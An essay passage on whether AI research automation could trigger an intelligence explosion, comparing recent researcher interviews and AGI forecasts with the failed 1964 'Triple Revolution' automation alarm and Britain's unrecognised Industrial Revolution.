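Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did, which suggests that people's distance from those companies affects what they believe.

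This could mean that insiders have seen more, or that people who expect explosive growth go to work where they think it will happen, but the interviews don't show which. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so the 25 who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than most researchers.

Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about future systems able to speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected internal use thought a company would not want to help its competitors, and would get more from scarce computing power by using it for research. A start-up founder disagreed, because companies have to show investors growing revenue. If companies do keep these systems internal, outsiders will be judging by older ones, and an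 acceleration could be well advanced before its effects became public. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant when he said that the best-informed people set the date of a breakthrough.

Forecasting has improved since the survey that Yudkowsky mocked, because organisations now ask the same people repeatedly and check their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of experts and superforecasters (forecasters with strong records), published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the institute's definition, AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

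In July 2026, the forecast date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, was October 2032. Different definitions probably explain much of the eighteen-year gap between forecasts, but people also disagree about which definition to use. Under the stricter one, AI could transform most office work and AGI would still not officially exist, because AI couldn't yet do a few occupations.

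The Forecasting Research Institute also found that its median expert seemed to substantially underestimate progress on benchmarks. Economists were similarly slow to adjust their estimates of American productivity growth. The experts may still be right about 2050, since AI systems have often done well on tests long before they were useful at work. But the finding is a good reason to distrust a forecaster who is calm about AI mainly because most experts are.

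### The automation alarm of 1964

People can also announce a revolution that does not happen. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Besides revolutions in weapons and human rights, it described one in "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The group believed cybernation would soon allow almost unlimited production with less and less human labour. They thought income could then no longer be distributed through jobs, so they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income as a right.

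They had some evidence. Unemployment had stayed above 5% for several years, and output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the post-war average of about 3%. But growth in any one year typically differed from its trend by about 1.5 percentage points, so a three-year average has a standard error of about 1.5/√3, or 0.9 points. The half-point speed-up they had found could easily have been chance.

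Congress set up a commission on the same subject that year, whose members included the economist Robert Solow and the trade union leader Walter Reuther. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, put growth in output per hour at about 2% a year before the Second World War and 3.2% a year since. The commission concluded that technical change had sped up, but that there had been no sharp break and one was unlikely in the next ten years. It blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand.

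Unemployment fell from 5.7% in 1963 to 3.8% in 1966, which supports the commission's rejection of the memorandum's warning. Productivity growth then slowed from around 1973, the opposite of what the memorandum implied. The commission had not foreseen the slowdown either, although it began well within the ten years it was considering.

Pauling, Myrdal and many of the others who signed the 1964 memorandum were distinguished, and they were mistaken, so a list of famous names is weak evidence that a change has begun. The signatories of 2026 do have better information, because several of them run the research they describe. They also claim less, since the memorandum declared that a new era of production had begun, whereas Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors wrote about what might happen. The mistake of 1964 is a good reason to ask for more evidence than three good years of growth, but it is not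 evidence about what AI can do now.

### Britain in 1800 and the present

The classical economists had a theory that ruled out lasting growth. Few economists now hold a theory that rules out a further acceleration, and some have written down the conditions under which one would happen. But sceptics of an intelligence explosion make an argument similar to Ricardo's. Ricardo assumed that farmers would need poorer land faster than improvements arrived, and that growth would therefore stop. The sceptics think that each new idea in AI will take more research to find than the one before, and that additional AI researchers will not keep up. Unlike Ricardo, people today are trying to measure whether research can keep up, but their estimates still allow either result.

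Statistics are far better than in Ricardo's day, when nobody knew output per head. But a few companies hold the figures that would first show an acceleration in AI research, and Toner and colleagues describe what the public gets as patchy and voluntary. A company's research director may therefore know something that officials do not. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes embedded auditors and compulsory reporting to close this gap. These measures would probably help governments more than another survey of experts would.

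AI's effect on the national accounts is still small, as cotton's would have been in Britain. But people have many other signs to look at this time, and AI is easier to see than a cotton mill was for a farmer in Kent, since hundreds of millions of people have used a chatbot. This familiarity may not help them much in recognising a takeoff. After ChatGPT appeared, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether its being smart in conversation meant that it was already AGI. In 2017 Yudkowsky had listed smart conversation as something that researchers said would convince them, but when it arrived, most of them decided that it was not enough.

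British observers had good reason to expect growth to fade, because past booms had. People today can look back on growth in the richest countries that stayed at much the same rate through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet. The *Heretical Thoughts on AI* discussion quotes an argument that anyone who had said online video would never contribute meaningfully to economic growth would have been right. Commenters objected that video calls let office work continue during the pandemic, and that someone who mends a tap with the help of a video adds nothing to measured output. AI has also had failed booms, followed by years in which funding and interest disappeared. Someone who relies on this record will expect AI to be another useful technology that doesn't change the growth trend, which was a good forecast for every earlier invention of the past century. They will therefore be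 slow to notice an exception, as Mill was in 1848.

Britons had no agreed name for the Industrial Revolution until the 1880s, but an AI takeoff was named in advance. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1964, and people now also speak of takeoff, the singularity, AGI and superintelligence. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

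People already have words for a takeoff, which should make them quicker to suspect one, but they use those words to mean different things. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that an intelligence explosion eventually sustains itself without human intervention. By that definition, a company whose AI leads a quarter of its research under human supervision is not undergoing one, however fast it is moving. By Christiano's definition, people would have to wait for world output to double in four years or in one. Amodei, however, said in 2026 that self-improvement had started.
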